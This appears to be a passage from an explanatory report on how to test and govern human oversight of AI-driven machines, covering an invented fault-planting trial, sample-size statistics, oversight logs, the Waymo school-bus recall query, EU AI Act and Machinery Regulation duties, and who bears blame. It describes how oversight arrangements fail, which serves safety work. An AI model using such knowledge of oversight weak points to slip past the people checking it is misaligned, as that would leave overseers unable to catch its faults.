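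### Comparing four arrangements

The most informative trial runs the same jobs and faults with the machine alone, a person alone, the machine with an automatic fallback, and the machine with a person who answers its alarms. In this invented trial, each arrangement handles 600 jobs, 60 of which contain a planted fault. Minutes lost are measured against the machine's time when nothing goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Faults missed | Needless interventions | Damaged parts | Minutes lost |
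|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 60 | 0 | 180 | 40 |
| Person alone | 8 | – | 25 | 300 |
| Machine with automatic fallback | 9 | 27 | 40 | 110 |
| Machine with a person | 7 | 20 | 30 | 160 |

Compared with the machine alone, the automatic fallback, a simple stop, saves 140 parts. Having an operator intervene saves 150, only ten more than the fallback, and takes 50 more minutes. A manager who left the fallback out of the comparison would credit the operator with the 140 parts that the stop could have saved.

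It is also worth testing the person working alone, because a person and an AI together can do worse than one of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to gain where the person was better than the AI and lose where the AI was better. Few of these tasks resembled work with a robot, so the result justifies running the comparison but doesn't predict its outcome.

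Operators in the trial should watch their normal number of machines and not know when a fault is coming. The trial should test the oversight arrangements in random order. Otherwise, tiredness at the end of the day may look like a defect in whichever arrangement came last.

### Planting the faults

A trial that only switches off lamps tests one kind of failure. A fuller set would include:

- a change in the surroundings, such as a dusty lens or an unfamiliar part
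- a frozen camera picture that still looks live
- a wrong recommendation, which the machine cannot carry out even if the operator accepts it
- a lost connection just after the operator has taken control
- an operator who doesn't answer before the deadline
- one fault that hits many machines at once

Nobody should stand within reach of the arm during these trials, and all protective stops should stay on. Engineers can use foam parts and a dummy hand, and try the riskiest faults in simulation first.

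To test the response to a fault that affects many machines, the manager could switch off the lamps over twelve arms that share an operator. The longest wait for the operator matters more than the average, since one arm may be holding something it cannot hold for long. The manager should also call the operator's emergency line during the trial, because San Francisco's dispatchers spent much of the blackout on hold.

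### How many trials are enough

If an arrangement misses a share p of faults, the chance that it catches n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 trials without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials without a miss gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

A test that requires a perfect score can fail good systems. An arrangement with a true miss rate of 1% would fail the 59-trial test 45% of the time. The manager can allow a miss or two by running more trials.

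| Misses allowed | Trials to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a system with a 1% miss rate passes | Trials to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |

The manager has to choose a row before testing starts. If the manager plans 59 trials but extends the test to 93 after a single miss, a system with a 5% miss rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. If engineers change the software after a miss, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

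The result applies only to the mix of faults in the trial. Fifty-nine trials with lamp failures don't test the response to frozen pictures, so five kinds of fault need 295 trials if each must meet the 5% limit separately. Twelve arms that fail together count as one trial because they share a cause and an operator, which makes rare, widespread faults very hard to test. Five blackout drills without a failure would show only that the oversight arrangement fails in fewer than 45% of blackouts. For such events, managers need queue calculations, simulations, and a fallback that stays safe if nobody answers.

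Operators also behave differently when faults come every few minutes. One planted fault per operator per shift is more realistic, and at that rate six operators would complete 59 trials in about ten working days. The manager should also look at each operator's results, because a pooled miss rate of 4% could come from one operator who misses a quarter of their faults while the others miss none.

### What the log must contain

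After a real failure, the manager has to work out which part of the arrangement failed, and needs more than the recommendation and the operator's answer to do so. The examples here continue the invented lamp failure at 10:42.

| Record | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and settings | Controller 4.2, alarm threshold 0.41 | Whether this was the system that passed the trials |
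| What the monitor saw | The camera pictures and a failure score of 0.63 | Whether the fault was visible in the data |
| What the software recommended | "Sort by hand", with two alternatives | Whether the advice was right |
| What the operator's screen showed | A copy of the screen, with the time each picture loaded | Whether the operator received what the software sent |
| Who answered | Operator 7, with two other requests open | Whether the person was free and had authority to act |
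| How fast | Alarm 10:42:03, on screen 10:42:05, answer 10:42:19 | Whether there was enough time |
| What followed | Arm held still, worker sorted 180 parts, none misplaced | Whether the action worked |

The copy of the operator's screen is the easiest record to leave out, even though it is the hardest to reconstruct later. It can show whether the picture had frozen, in which case the operator may have given a sensible answer about a scene that had since changed. The published account of the Austin school bus incident does not include this record.

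All the machines and the operator's screen need a common clock, since an error of a second can make an answer appear to come before the request. The log should include requests that nobody answered, and a copy should be stored on a device that keeps its power if the machine loses it. The log also records how people work, minute by minute. If managers use it to rank operators by speed, operators will learn to answer quickly instead of looking carefully.

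### Checking a remedy after release: Waymo and the school buses

Tests before release and tests of a later fix can both miss a fault. On 6 November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a recall query into Waymo's cars to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed a defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

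Waymo's software could let a car drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The company told the regulator, NHTSA, that it had updated all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and filed the recall on 10 December. NHTSA now says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. Its query seeks to establish whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

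In December 2025, Waymo believed that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company now points to "significant improvements" and says it has received no citations since March, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports. It also argues that recall procedures do not suit software that it improves continuously, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo faces recall query as school bus violations persist*.

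The regulator and Waymo could both be right. Most incidents may have come after November 2025 but before the end of March 2026, when a later improvement took effect. The months after the update also included more school days than the months before it, so most incidents could have come after the update even if the incident rate had not changed. To judge the remedy, outsiders would need the number of incidents per month and how often the cars met a stopped bus, but the regulator has kept the totals confidential.

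Local figures give some idea of what a convincing check would involve. Austin ISD, the city's school district, counted 19 violations in the first months of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. Wilson places all 19 after the update, but this conflicts with the district's letter. By January the total had reached 24, even though Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

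If the rate were still 1.5 violations a week, there would be only a 5% chance of two school weeks without one. Showing that the rate had fallen by 90% would take about 20 school weeks without a violation. Waymo's period without citations is roughly that long, which would be strong evidence of such a fall if every violation led to a citation and the cars met as many buses as before, but neither condition is certain. Bot Mutiny could not explain why the regulator's summary lists eight citations from Austin when the district documented 19 violations there.

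Detection also varies between cities. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin has cameras on its buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, the opposite of what the company claims. Neither comparison can be checked without public data on how often the cars meet stopped buses.

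The January incident in Austin also shows why a remedy must be tested on the whole system, including the remote agents. The car had stopped, but a remote agent's wrong answer let it proceed. A staged test of the car alone would not have exposed this mistake, even with more buses.

Koopman asks when a company should withdraw its cars while it looks for a remedy. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off, and Waymo refused. But when its cars had trouble with freeway construction zones in 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to a recall report filed with NHTSA. It began updating the cars on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The restriction prevented further incidents of that kind while engineers worked on the software, and it did not depend on the first remedy being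 right. Avoiding school buses is harder because they travel throughout a city, but their hours are predictable.

### The legal duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

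Article 14 does not apply directly to machinery. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems and moved machinery to a part of the Act under which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few provisions apply. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. As of December 2026, the dates are:

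| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 applies to AI in listed high-risk uses, including some software that assigns work to people or evaluates them |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 applies to high-risk AI in the products that remain directly under the Act |
| By 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery apply |

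*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out the text of the amendment, which lists the provisions that the machinery rules must reflect. The list includes Article 14 and the provisions on logs, quality management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, but not Article 26. The manufacturer of a cobot will therefore have to make oversight possible, but this amendment will not oblige the factory to give the overseer enough training or authority. General workplace safety law still applies to the factory, but it has much less detail on how to oversee a learned controller.

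The Machinery Regulation already requires that people can correct machines with "self-evolving" behaviour at all times, and that these machines stay within their defined task and space of movement. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and companies must keep this data for a year. An outside body must assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. On the sorting line, this assessment requirement could cover a camera system that learns to recognise hands and stops the arm, but not the classifier that chooses a box. The date of application also matters in Northern Ireland, where the Department for the Economy (2026) has assessed the changes.

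A duty to make people aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers and pays too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. They also question whether the law should require awareness instead of addressing the risk itself. Experimental evidence supports them, since training and instructions have not prevented automation bias. A regulator could check whether operators rejected wrong recommendations planted as a test far more easily than whether they were aware of the bias.

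Liability law gives companies another reason to keep logs. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes the product was defective.

#### Remote assistants

Rules for the people who assist driverless vehicles vary widely. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving or approve a manoeuvre. The supervisor is obliged to approve a manoeuvre only if the vehicle's data are sufficient to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and, if it would endanger someone, put itself in a safe state instead. If its own sensors recognised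 the danger, a car under this rule could not pass a school bus just because a person had typed "No".

American rules come mainly from the states. Since July 2026, California has required driverless-car companies to keep a telephone line for emergency services and fit their cars with a two-way voice link. If one of these cars breaks a traffic law, the police can send the manufacturer a notice. Senator Markey's bill would add federal requirements for remote assistants.

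### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people near an automated system often take the blame for failures they could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled a valve to close, and operators thought the valve had closed when it was actually stuck open.

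Responsibility is harder to assign in a later case, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic stops, and relied on a safety driver to intervene. The system did not alert the driver, who was looking at a phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. The driver neglected a duty, but Uber had assigned a monotonous monitoring task, which people do poorly, without automatic braking as a backup.

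In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that they have two flaws. People are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require, and the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe while letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before the public reviews the decision. Green's subject is government decisions such as bail and benefits, but a factory manager could meet the same standard of evidence with the trials described above.

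Workers sometimes know things that the software does not, and a company with no duty to listen to them could leave that knowledge unused. A duty like Article 14 of the EU AI Act also falls first on the provider, who has to build the stop button and the display. Without that duty, an operator might have no means to intervene. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists what an effective overseer needs: the power to change what the system does, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions.

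Green's objection is stronger against laws that merely require a human to be present than against laws that require evidence of what the human can do. Article 14 falls between the two because it requires "effective" oversight but leaves most of the proof to technical standards. The duty could improve safety if those standards require trials with realistic workloads and planted faults, but Green's criticism will apply in full if they require only a training certificate and a warning about automation bias.

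Responsibility should go to whoever had the authority, information and time to prevent the failure. The log makes it possible to decide this case by case.

| What the log shows | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The operator had 20 seconds and two clear pictures, and was watching a film | The operator, and the manager if this was common |
| The request waited 50 seconds in a queue, with a deadline of 20 | The manager who set the staffing |
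| The screen showed a frozen picture as live | The manufacturer of the display |
| The software installed an update that nobody had tested with the monitor | Whoever approved the update |
| The operator wanted to stop the line but needed a supervisor's permission | The manager who withheld the authority |

More than one failure can contribute to the same accident, and an operator's mistake does not excuse the others. A company can settle much of the responsibility beforehand. For each intervention, the manager writes down who may act, what that person will see, and how long they will have, then checks that time against the slower responses from the trials. If the slower operators took 30 seconds and the machine allows 20, the manager cannot fairly assign them the task. Operators also need to be able to stop a machine, or refuse to watch an additional one, without being punished for the lost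 output.
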